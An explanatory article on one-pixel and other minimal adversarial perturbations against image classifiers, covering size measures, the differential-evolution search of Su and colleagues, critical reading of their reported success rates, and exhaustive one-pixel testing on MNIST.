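# One-pixel and other minimal adversarial perturbations as tests of deep neural network robustness

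## Background: image classifiers and the size of a change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which have a very large number of numerical weights that are fitted to labelled pictures during training. These networks label new pictures with high accuracy, but a computer search can usually find a slightly altered copy of a picture that the network mislabels and a person would still label correctly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation. The one-pixel attack of 2017 is an extreme case, changing a single dot of the image. The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label is one measure of a network's robustness, which is how stable its labels are under changes that ought not to matter.

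### Images, scores and the decision boundary

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels. A grey pixel holds one number, its brightness, and a colour pixel holds three, one each for its red, green and blue channels. Common image formats use 8 bits to store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

Most experiments on minimal perturbations use one of three public image collections, MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, provide 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, frog, truck and so on), 10,000 of them for testing. The binary version stores each picture as 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 red values followed by 1,024 green and 1,024 blue. Russakovsky, Deng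 and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 14,197,122 images in the full ImageNet collection. Their yearly contest uses a subset with 1,000 object categories and one correct label per photograph. ImageNet photographs vary in size, and experimenters commonly scale them to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Collection | Grid | Numbers per image | Classes | One pixel as a share of the image |
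|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 0.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 0.10% |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.002% |

The last column matters for interpreting "one-pixel" results, because one CIFAR-10 pixel covers the same fraction of its image as 49 pixels of an ImageNet photograph.

A neural network is a function from this grid to a list of scores. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, write it as a chain of layers, $f(x) = f^{(k)}(\cdots f^{(2)}(f^{(1)}(x)))$, where each layer's output is the next layer's input. Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a layer slides a small window of weights across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, with high values where the local pattern matches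 the weights. Later layers repeat this on the new grids, so their values depend on larger and larger patches of the original image. The final layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function often converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which papers report as the network's confidence.

How close a network is to changing its answer depends on the gap between the top scores. Write $f_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ and $y$ for the correct class. The margin is

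$$\text{margin}(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x).$$

If a picture of a cat scores 5.2 for "cat" and 4.9 for "dog", with everything else lower, the margin is 0.3. A perturbation that lowers the cat score by 0.2 and raises the dog score by 0.2 changes the margin to −0.1, so the network misclassifies the picture.

Geometrically, every possible CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 axes, one for each number in the image. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the network's answer switches from one class to another, and a perturbation is a step that may cross it. The margin differs from the distance to the boundary because it is measured in units of score rather than pixel value. An image with a large margin can still lie very near the boundary if the scores change steeply around that image.

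### The discovery of adversarial examples

Spammers were altering their emails to get past automatic filters long before anyone worried about photographs. The surprise for image recognition came when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, went looking for the nearest wrong answer to a given picture. One would expect a network that does well on new images to give the same label to two images that look identical. They tested this by posing an optimisation problem. For an image $x$ with $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a wrong class $l$, find the perturbation $r$ that solves

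$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The goal is to find the shortest change $r$ that makes the network answer $l$ while every pixel value stays in the allowed range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated the solution with a standard optimiser, balancing the length of $r$ against the network's error on the label $l$.

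"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported an adversarial example for every image tried, on every network studied. Small changes to assorted photographs made AlexNet, an ImageNet network, classify them as "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

One small MNIST network misclassified every image after a search for adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058, but made no errors with random noise of size 0.1. The direction of the change evidently mattered much more than its size. The perturbations also affected a second network, which Szegedy and colleagues trained on a separate half of the MNIST training images. Adversarial examples built for the first network caused only 5.9% errors in the second at their original size, but 43% when the perturbations were enlarged to 0.1. Random noise of that size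 caused 2.7% errors.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the input space, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered something simpler: many tiny changes add up. Consider a linear model, whose score is just a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the input numbers. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If no number may move by more than $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice moves each one by exactly $\epsilon$, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. With $n$ numbers and an average weight of magnitude $m$, the score then rises by

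$$\epsilon \, m \, n.$$

The effect grows with $n$, even though no single number changes by more than $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 1/255$, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and $m = 0.1$, each number contributes about 0.0004. Over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image the total is 1.2, four times the margin of the cat above. Over the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet photograph it would be 59, if the average weight stayed the same. Random noise has a weak effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.1 and each step has a random sign, the total for the CIFAR-10 image is typically about 0.02.

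Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their usual building blocks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. In place of the weights they used the gradient of the training loss $J$, which gives, for each input number, the direction that makes the network's error grow:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. They named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs a single gradient computation, and with $\epsilon = 0.007$ it changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, on a photograph of a panda. On MNIST one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That test used $\epsilon = 0.25$, which is not a small change, though MNIST digits are nearly pure ink or no ink and people can still read them.

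The method's success supports the explanation but is far from proving it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the explanation's linearity assumption. A ReLU-type network is piecewise linear, and if the explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial copy would lie in the same linear piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. Small contributions can still add up across pieces, so the idea of accumulation may still hold, but the formula $\epsilon m n$ is exact only for a linear model. The formula also relies on thousands of small contributions, which a one-pixel change does not provide.

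### Three measures of size

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how its size is measured. The L0 size is the number of pixels that change. The L2 size is the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number in the image.

A colour image of two by two pixels consists of twelve numbers, each between 0 and 1. Perturbation A changes only the top-left pixel, from (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.3, 0.7). The changes are +0.6, −0.2 and +0.3, so its L2 size is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.04 + 0.09} = 0.7$. Perturbation B adds 0.02 to all twelve numbers.

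| | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one pixel repainted | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B: every number nudged | 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

A is the smaller perturbation by L0, and B by the other two measures.

Perturbation A changes three numbers, yet its L0 size is 1. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, define the measure for colour images so that a pixel counts once if any of its channels changes:

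$$\|\delta\|_0 = \sum_{i} \max_{j \in \{R,G,B\}} \mathbb{1}[\delta_{ij} \neq 0].$$

They count pixels rather than channels because they use L0 to test how a network copes with failed pixels, or with large local changes such as a sticker on an object or dirt on a windshield, which alter a spot's whole colour. Counting by channel would give A a size of 3, and a limit of one would let a search change a pixel's red value but not also its green or blue. The limit on L0 is called the pixel budget, $k$. A search with $k = 5$ may change up to five pixels and give each of them any colour.

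A sparse perturbation and a spread-out one can have nearly the same L2 size. Turning one black CIFAR-10 pixel white has an L2 size of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, while changing all 3,072 red, green and blue values by 8/255, a common limit in CIFAR-10 benchmarks, has a size of about 1.74. The first change is easy to see but affects only one of the image's 1,024 pixels, while the second affects every pixel and is hard to see. Croce and Hein regard spread-out changes as unrealistic, since little in the world shifts every pixel by a tiny, carefully chosen amount, but they concede that unrestricted sparse changes are usually easy to spot. Robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to the other. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a network robust to spread-out changes may be substantially weaker against sparse ones.

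### What a search reports, and what its failure means

A targeted search must produce one chosen wrong class, such as "ostrich", while an untargeted search is easier because any wrong class will do. A white-box search uses the network's weights and gradients, as the fast gradient sign method does. A black-box search uses only the network's outputs. The attacker submits a candidate image, reads the scores (or, in the hardest setting, only the winning label) and uses them to choose the next candidate. The effort of a search is usually measured in queries, where one query is one evaluation of the network on one candidate. Scionis and colleagues also count each backward pass, the computation that yields a gradient, so query totals from different papers are not always directly comparable.

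The success rate of a search is the share of tested images for which it finds a misclassified version. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the search fails to break. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and a search breaks 300 of those 900, the success rate on the 900 is 33% and robust accuracy is 60%. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% robust accuracy when every number in the image may change by up to 8/255.

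A successful search produces an image that anyone can run through the network to confirm the error, but a failed search shows only that this method found nothing with this many queries. A CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion one-pixel variants (1,024 positions times 256³ colours), and a typical search tries a minute fraction of them. Let $d^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network wrong on $x$. Any perturbation that a successful search returns is at least this large, so a search can count an image as safe at a limit $\epsilon$ when it is not. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

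The error can be large. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that other researchers quickly broke most proposed defences. A frequent cause was gradient masking, where a defence degrades the gradients that a white-box search relies on but leaves the adversarial examples in place. A reader therefore cannot tell from a high score alone whether the network is strong or the search was weak. Only verification can settle this, by proving that no perturbation within the limit changes the network's answer, and each proof covers a single image.

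Even an exact robust accuracy would be an average at one chosen limit. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 doesn't show how vulnerable the most easily attacked images are. Scionis and colleagues found that moving the limit away from the standard benchmark value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

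People run these searches either to attack a system or to test it. An attacker profits from the wrong answer, as when a malicious file passes for a harmless one, although researchers dispute whether any real attacker would bother with single pixels. A tester uses the search to find failures that could happen by chance, without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A search that targets failures may expose it in far fewer trials, but it does not estimate how often the failing input would turn up by chance.

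## The first one-pixel search and what it found

Single-pixel changes appeared in the literature almost a year before the attack that made them famous. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) asked whether changing one pixel could make a network misclassify an image, and how strong the change would have to be. They called a pixel critical if changing it alone caused a misclassification. They searched for critical pixels in images that the network classified correctly. They picked positions at random, overwrote the colour there with values of a preset strength, and checked the classification each time. They made half as many tries per image as it had pixels.

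At the strongest setting, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 images were critical. But, as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledged, strong settings could push a pixel outside the valid range of values, so the 80% figure does not apply to real images. Even at the mildest setting, they found errors, including an automobile classified as a truck and a cat classified as a dog. They then used a search that stays within the valid range but changes about 30 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels.

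In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel and searched for an effective position and colour. They credited Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan with the only earlier mention of one-pixel changes, but said their work had no quantitative results. That criticism is too harsh, because Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did count critical pixels, though they did not search for the most damaging valid colour.

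Su and colleagues limited the attack to one pixel for two reasons. Restricting the number of altered pixels is a simple way to keep a perturbation inconspicuous without a formula for what people notice. They also wanted to explore a few thin slices of the space around an image, whereas earlier work had searched a small ball around it.

### How the search works

Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to class $t$ on image $x$. For a chosen wrong class $t$, the search looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

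$$\max_{\delta} \; p_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \le 1.$$

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong class and searched for the smallest change to the image that would produce it. The one-pixel search instead changes the colour of a single pixel, by any amount, to make the wrong class as probable as possible. Each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image accounts for three of the input space's 3,072 dimensions, so the permitted images lie on 1,024 three-dimensional slices that all pass through the original image. The search must choose both a slice (the pixel) and a point on it (the pixel's new colour).

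Gradients are of limited use in this search because they describe the effect of very small changes, while the best colour may be far from the original. A black-box searcher also cannot compute them. Su and colleagues therefore used differential evolution, a general-purpose optimiser that Storn and Price published in 1997. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, builds new candidates from old ones and discards the worse of each pair. Their search needs the network's probabilities, so it would not work unchanged on a system that returns only the winning label.

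The search for one image and one target class runs as follows.

1. Draw 400 candidates at random. A candidate is five numbers, $(x, y, R, G, B)$: the position of a pixel and its new colour. On CIFAR-10 the coordinates come uniformly from 1 to 32, and the colours from a bell curve with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
2. Paint each candidate's pixel onto a fresh copy of the image, run the copy through the network, and record the probability of the target class. This probability is the candidate's fitness.
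3. Give each of the 400 candidates a child, made by combining three randomly chosen members of the population.
4. Measure the child's fitness. If it is higher than its parent's, the child takes the parent's place. If not, the parent stays.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations, which comes to 40,000 queries for the children.

The combination in step 3 is

$$\text{child} = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3}),$$

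where $r1$, $r2$ and $r3$ are the three random picks and the scale $F$ is 0.5. Suppose that the picks are (10, 12, 200, 30, 30), (20, 8, 100, 90, 250) and (14, 4, 60, 10, 50). The second minus the third is (6, 4, 40, 80, 200), and half of that is (3, 2, 20, 40, 100). Adding this to the first pick gives the child (13, 14, 220, 70, 130), a pinkish pixel three columns and two rows away from the reddish one it started from.

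Anyone who reimplements the method from an earlier text by Su and colleagues will find a plus sign inside the bracket where the minus sign should be, which must be a misprint. With a plus, the example would give (27, 18, 280, 80, 180), and the red value of 280 exceeds the limit of 255. The average coordinate in the first generation is 16.5, so the average child would have a coordinate of 33, outside the 32-pixel-wide grid.

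The subtraction also adjusts the step size automatically. Early on, the candidates are scattered over the whole image, so the differences between them are large and children land far from their starting points. Once many candidates have gathered around a promising position and colour, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments. Each child competes only with its own parent, so a strong candidate in one corner of the image does not displace a mediocre one elsewhere that might lead to something better. Many versions of differential evolution add crossover, in which a child keeps some of its parent's numbers, but Su and colleagues left it out.

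The search could also stop early. In the latest version of the paper, a targeted search on CIFAR-10 ends once the target class's probability exceeds 90%, while the earlier version puts the threshold at 50%. Both versions report the same success rate and confidence for one of the networks, so the change probably corrects the description rather than reflecting a new experiment. Both thresholds are higher than necessary, since the network predicts a class as soon as its probability exceeds that of every other class. Continuing past that point takes more queries and raises the confidence that the paper reports.

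### Results on the Kaggle images

Su and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network that were common at the time. AllConv consists almost entirely of convolutional layers, Network in Network (NiN) alternates ordinary windows with one-by-one windows, and VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers with three-by-three windows. Before any attack, each network classified between 83% and 88% of images correctly, which is low by later standards. The results below therefore describe networks of the mid-2010s.

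For each network, they drew 500 images from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set published by Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. They ran nine targeted searches per image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if at least one search worked. The table gives the rates from the latest version of the paper, along with results on the original test set and from random guessing.

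| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any attack | 85.6% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| Targeted success, Kaggle images | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Untargeted success, Kaggle images | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Random search, Kaggle images | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Untargeted success, original test images | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The targeted success rate was about 20% over nine classes, so changing one pixel could move an average image into roughly two other classes. All nine searches failed on some images, but changing one pixel in a photograph of a dog could make AllConv classify it as any of the other nine classes, each time with a confidence near 100%.

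The successes clustered in certain pairs of classes. Cats were easily turned into dogs but hardly ever into automobiles. A success rate counts both errors equally, although mistaking a cat for a dog in a picture 32 pixels wide is less alarming than mistaking it for an automobile. Success rates between two classes were usually about equal in both directions, with a few exceptions. On NiN, for example, ships were easy to turn into other classes, but other classes were hard to turn into ships. Su and colleagues suggested that the shape of the decision boundary and the images' distance from it could cause this imbalance. The exceptions differed from network to network, so they probably reflect the individual network more than the pictures.

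Changing three pixels instead of one doubled the targeted success rate on AllConv, to 40.57%, and raised the untargeted rate to 86.53%. With five pixels, the rates were 44.00% and 86.34%. The effect of the two extra pixels is unclear because Su and colleagues name AllConv as the network for the five-pixel run in one place and NiN in another.

A successful one-pixel search took an average of 16,000 queries (40 generations of 400) for AllConv, 12,400 (31 generations) for NiN and 20,000 (50 generations) for VGG16. Even 20,000 queries cover only about one in 860,000 of the 17 billion one-pixel variants of a CIFAR-10 image, so the probabilities evidently guided the search well. The perturbations it found were small only by the L0 measure. On average, each colour channel of the altered pixel changed by 123 to 145 out of a possible 255, depending on the network. A change that large is often visible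 to anyone who looks for it.

The method also worked on larger photographs, though less often. Su and colleagues ran an untargeted search against AlexNet, with photographs scaled to 227 by 227 pixels. The search now minimized the probability of the true class and stopped once it fell below 5%. Changing one pixel changed the predicted class for 16.04% of the photographs, after an average of 25,600 queries. The winning class, out of 1,000, had an average probability of only 22.91%, so the network usually had low confidence in its wrong answer. A longer search might have done better, because the limit was 40,000 queries, the same as on CIFAR-10, although there were 50 times as many pixel positions to try.

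The AlexNet rate is the least certain figure in the paper. The latest version gives the sample as 105 photographs, and an earlier one gives it as 150. With 105, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 10% and 24% because of sampling error alone. A still earlier version reported a rate of 41.22% on 600 photographs from a different part of ImageNet, with an average confidence of 5.52%. Su and colleagues warn that how photographs are cropped and scaled can affect the success rate, and they tried only one method.

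### Why the rate fell on clean images

On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the search succeeded on 22.60% of images for AllConv, 35.20% for NiN and 31.40% for VGG16. The rates on the Kaggle images were three times as high for AllConv and twice as high for NiN and VGG16.

The images themselves are part of the reason. The Kaggle set contains 300,000 images, and Su and colleagues saw on inspection that many were rotated, clipped or blurred, or had a few random bad pixels. Kaggle did not release the procedure for altering them. Su and colleagues argued that such noise makes the set more realistic. It also makes a network less confident, which tends to leave a smaller margin for a single pixel to overcome.

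On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network classified correctly, but on the Kaggle set they attacked every image and took the network's own prediction as the true label. A success on the Kaggle set therefore means that one pixel changed the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction had been correct. If the network classified a frog as a cat and one pixel changed the prediction to frog, the search counted this as a success. It should not count, because the altered image is classified correctly and so is not an adversarial example.

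The table allows a rough estimate of how much this second difference matters. AllConv misclassified 14.4% of images. Suppose that one pixel could change its answer on every one of those, and on 22.60% of the rest, as on the clean images. The total would be

$$14.4\% + 0.856 \times 22.60\% = 33.7\%,$$

about half of the 68.71% that Su and colleagues reported. The same sum gives 43.5% for NiN and 42.9% for VGG16, again far short of the reported rates. Including misclassified images can therefore explain at most a quarter to a third of the gap, unless the networks were wrong much more often on the Kaggle images than their stated accuracies suggest. Most of the gap must come from the noisier pictures or from changes in the set-up. For the clean test Su and colleagues retrained the networks, with small alterations to two of them, and had the search stop as soon as the wrong class overtook the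 right one. The earlier stop helps to explain why the average confidence in the wrong answer was lower on clean images, at 54% to 60% against 68% to 79%.

The network that looked most robust also changed with the images. The attack succeeded least often against VGG16 on the Kaggle images and against AllConv on the clean ones. With 500 images per network, AllConv's lead over NiN on the clean images is too large to be chance, but the difference between NiN and VGG16 could be chance. A comparison of networks' resistance to one-pixel changes should therefore use the kind of images they will process in practice.

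In the clean-data experiment, Su and colleagues ran a direct untargeted search, which only tries to lower the score of the right answer, and also nine targeted searches per image, each aiming for a particular wrong answer. They pooled the targeted results over 300 images, as they had done on the Kaggle set. The pooled success rates were 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, almost the same as those of the direct search, which used a fraction of the computation.

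### Is one pixel enough for most images?

The paper compares the one-pixel search with two earlier methods on the original test set. According to the caption, one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", but the success rates beside it are only 35.20% for NiN and 31.40% for VGG16. The claim fits the Kaggle results but not the results on clean images, 65% to 77% of which withstood the search, depending on the network.

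The search may have missed some vulnerable images, and Su and colleagues expected a larger population or more generations to find more. That is a fair defence of the claim, but their experiment cannot show how many images the search missed. For "most" to be true on AllConv, the vulnerable share would have to be more than twice what they measured. Settling the question would take an exhaustive search over pixels or a proof.

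Measured robust accuracy is more useful. If the retrained networks were about as accurate as those in the table, as Su and colleagues intended, then AllConv classified about 66% of all test images correctly and withstood the search on them, compared with about 57% for NiN and VGG16. Even these upper bounds are well below the 83% to 87% accuracy that the same networks would have without an attack.

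Changing one pixel caused NiN and VGG16 to misclassify about a third of images. The other methods in the comparison changed many more pixels and succeeded far more often. The local search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan made NiN misclassify 97.89% of images by changing 33 pixels on average, and VGG16 misclassify 97.98% by changing 30. The fast gradient sign method, which changes all 1,024 pixels slightly, succeeded on 93.67% of images for NiN and 90.93% for VGG16.

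Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, later ran the same search on a larger sample of CIFAR-10 images, again counting only successes against images the network had classified correctly. Among 5,000 images, they found a successful pixel for 1,638 (33%) on ResNet, a much deeper network, and for 2,934 (59%) on LeNet, a small early design. The ResNet rate is in line with the clean-data rates above. The LeNet rate is a majority, so "most images" can be true of a weak enough network.

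### The headline figure and its versions

Published sources give at least three different success rates for this experiment. The latest version of the paper gives 67.97%, the plain average of the three untargeted rates on the Kaggle images. An earlier version gives 68.36% because it put the rate for NiN at 72.85% rather than 71.66%. The oldest figure, 70.97%, still appears in surveys. Yuan and colleagues quote it, and so does *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), together with an average confidence of 97.47%. Later versions of the paper changed the confidence more than the success rate, lowering it to 73–74%.

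The three success rates differ by only three percentage points, but the texts disagree more seriously about which images were attacked. An early text presented the rates of 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% as results on the CIFAR-10 test set, with no mention of Kaggle. A later text gives the same numbers as results on the Kaggle images and adds the clean-data experiment. Anyone who learned of the attack from the early text, or from a survey based on it, could believe that changing one pixel causes misclassification of 70% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, when the clean-data rate is between 23% and 35%. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) prints both sets of rates side by side, which is better practice.

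### How far random guessing gets

Finding a pixel whose alteration changes the network's answer shows that at least one such pixel exists. For a tester worried about accidental damage, the number of such pixels matters more. Su and colleagues provided some evidence about this number by comparing their method with random search, which repeatedly changes a random pixel of the original image to a random colour and checks the network's answer.

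Random search succeeded on 49.70% of the Kaggle images for AllConv, 41.72% for NiN and 15.57% for VGG16. Its success rate was nearly three-quarters that of differential evolution for AllConv, but only a quarter for VGG16. Much of AllConv's vulnerability can therefore be found by chance. Su and colleagues concluded that vulnerable pixels are quite common in the first two networks but not in VGG16.

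Estimating how common these failures are requires knowing the number of random guesses, but the paper gives conflicting figures. It describes 100 random tries per image, then states that both methods used 80,000 evaluations, which is twice the 40,000 that the settings for differential evolution allow in a single search. A hundred tries have an even chance of exposing a fault if about 0.7% of an image's one-pixel variants trigger it, whereas with 80,000 tries, one variant in 115,000 is enough. A single stray pixel would be a real hazard if half the images fail within 100 random changes, but accidental one-pixel failures would be rare for most images if it takes tens of thousands.

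The comparison is also uneven because the rates for differential evolution pool nine targeted searches per image, which together could use up to 360,000 queries. All of these rates come from the Kaggle images, which are noisy and include misclassified pictures, so they probably overstate how often a random pixel would change the network's answer on a clean photograph.

Vargas and Su measured more cleanly how much the pixel's position matters. They took each successful one-pixel change from their 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and applied the same change at one randomly chosen position in the same image. It still worked for 3.1% of those images on ResNet and 4.9% on LeNet. On average, a change that works at one position therefore also works at roughly 32 of the 1,024 positions on ResNet and 50 on LeNet. These images were already known to be vulnerable, and the search had already found a damaging colour,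 so a random colour on a random image should succeed less often.

### Five fainter pixels

The one-pixel search put no price on a garish colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, raised the pixel budget to five and added such a price. A candidate now consisted of five positions and five colours, and the search minimised

$$0.25\, p_y(x+\delta) + 0.75\, C(\delta),$$

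where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and $C$ grows with the average colour change of the altered pixels. The heavier weight on $C$ makes the search prefer faint changes, even at some cost in success. All searches were untargeted. They typically ran to the limit of 40,000 queries.

The follow-up also varied the differential evolution settings that the first paper had fixed. The table shows results for two values of the scale $F$, with almost no crossover. "Colour change" is the average change per channel of an altered pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

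| | Success, F = 0.5 | Colour change | Success, F = 0.1 | Colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 72.29% | 24.64 | 71.86% | 20.44 |
| NiN | 78.24% | 18.99 | 77.64% | 14.76 |
| VGG16 | 61.28% | 24.62 | 56.49% | 22.98 |
| AlexNet | 26.69% | 6.19 | 31.87% | 2.36 |

The paper's summary combines the CIFAR-10 success rates from $F = 0.5$ with the smaller colour changes from $F = 0.1$, which makes the method look slightly better than it was at either setting.

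On the CIFAR-10 networks, changing five pixels slightly worked about as well as changing one pixel strongly had on the Kaggle images. For AllConv at $F = 0.1$, the average change per channel fell from 123 steps to about 20. If the change is spread evenly over the channels, the L2 size falls from 0.84 to 0.31, although the L0 size is five times as large. Su and colleagues again allowed images that the network already misclassified, so the success rates are not limited to correctly classified images.

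That choice matters most for AlexNet, which misclassifies about 43% of photographs before any attack. Images on which the network was already wrong or undecided may account for many of the successes. Otherwise, it is hard to believe that changing five pixels by two or three steps each had a success rate of 31.87%, when changing one pixel by an average of 158 steps had a rate of 16.04%. The sample was 250 photographs.

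The search settings mostly had little effect on the success rate. On AllConv, raising $F$ from 0.1 to 0.9 with moderate crossover moved the rate from 70.63% to 72.00%, and nine combinations of crossover settings all gave rates between 70.86% and 72.29%. With 500 images, differences this small could be due to chance. The effect of $F$ on colour is more convincing, since a small $F$ gave fainter colour changes on every network.

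Su and colleagues found that crossover, which let a child keep its parent's positions while taking new colours, or the reverse, did not help the search. If some positions were vulnerable to almost any colour, or some colours harmful almost anywhere, such exchanges should have produced good candidates quickly. They therefore inferred that a damaging change needs a particular colour at a particular place. Vargas and Su's test at random positions is consistent with this, though they also found that pixels next to a vulnerable one are often vulnerable too. Later black-box methods have dropped the evolving population. *GreedyPixel* (2025) goes through the image pixel by pixel, in an order derived from a substitute network, and keeps a change only if it brings the target network closer to an error.

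## Faster and exhaustive searches for a single pixel

One-pixel searches can miss a damaging pixel because they try so few candidates. A CIFAR-10 image has 17 billion one-pixel variants, and a full run of differential evolution, at 40,000 queries, tries about two in every million of them. A greyscale MNIST digit has so few variants that a computer can try them all.

| Image | Positions | All one-pixel variants | Extreme colours only |
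|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 200,704 | 1,568 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 1,024 | 17.2 billion | 8,192 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 50,176 | 842 billion | 401,408 |

The last column counts only the variants that set every channel of the pixel to 0 or 255. This leaves two possible values for a grey pixel and eight for a colour pixel: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. Trying all eight at every position of a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, whereas successful targeted searches by Su and colleagues took 12,400 to 20,000 on average. The same 8,192 queries also cover every wrong class, because each query returns the scores for all ten classes. Su and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes.

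### When the extreme colours are enough

The possible colours of a pixel form a cube with red, green and blue as its axes and the extreme colours at its eight corners. Let $m(c)$ be the margin when one chosen pixel has colour $c$ and the rest of the image stays the same. Trying only the corners is enough if $m$ is lowest at a corner. This is always true when $m$ is linear, because increasing a channel then changes the margin in only one direction, so the margin is lowest at one end of the channel's range.

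A weaker condition, concavity, is also sufficient. Any colour $c$ in the cube is a weighted average of the corners $v_1, \dots, v_8$, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. If $m$ is concave, then

$$m(c) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i\, m(v_i) \;\ge\; \min_i m(v_i),$$

so no colour inside the cube can do more damage than the worst corner.

Real networks need not satisfy either condition. Many of them use rectifiers, which replace negative numbers with zero and so put bends in the margin. Take a grey pixel with brightness $v$ between 0 and 1, and suppose that the margin is

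$$m(v) = 0.1 - \max(0, v - 0.3) + 2\max(0, v - 0.5).$$

The margin is 0.1 for a black pixel and 0.4 for a white one, so the network is right at both extremes. At $v = 0.5$ the margin is −0.1. The network is wrong for every brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, which is a fifth of all grey values, so a tester who tried only black and white would miss the fault.

A misclassification caused by an extreme colour is therefore as real as any other, but testing all eight extremes without finding one doesn't prove that no other colour would cause one. Testing only the extremes also doesn't show how small a change would have been enough. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan noticed that on low-resolution images the chosen pixel often needed only a small change.

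### Trying every variant on MNIST

In *AESOP*, Nam and Kil (2023) ran an exhaustive search on all 10,000 MNIST test images. For each image, they recorded the network's classification, set each of the 784 pixels to each of the 256 grey values in turn, and noted every combination of pixel and value that changed the classification. Each modified image can be tested independently, so a graphics processor can evaluate many at once.

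They tested three convolutional networks, all with an accuracy above 99.6%. The robust accuracy in the table follows from their counts.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | ten, 3 × 3 windows | five, 5 × 5 windows | four, 7 × 7 windows |
| Ordinary error | 0.22% | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| Images whose answer one pixel can change | 2.16% | 1.02% | 0.96% |
| Robust accuracy for one pixel | 97.62–97.84% | 98.71–98.98% | 98.71–99.04% |
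| Search time per image | 18.3 s | 15.6 s | 15.0 s |

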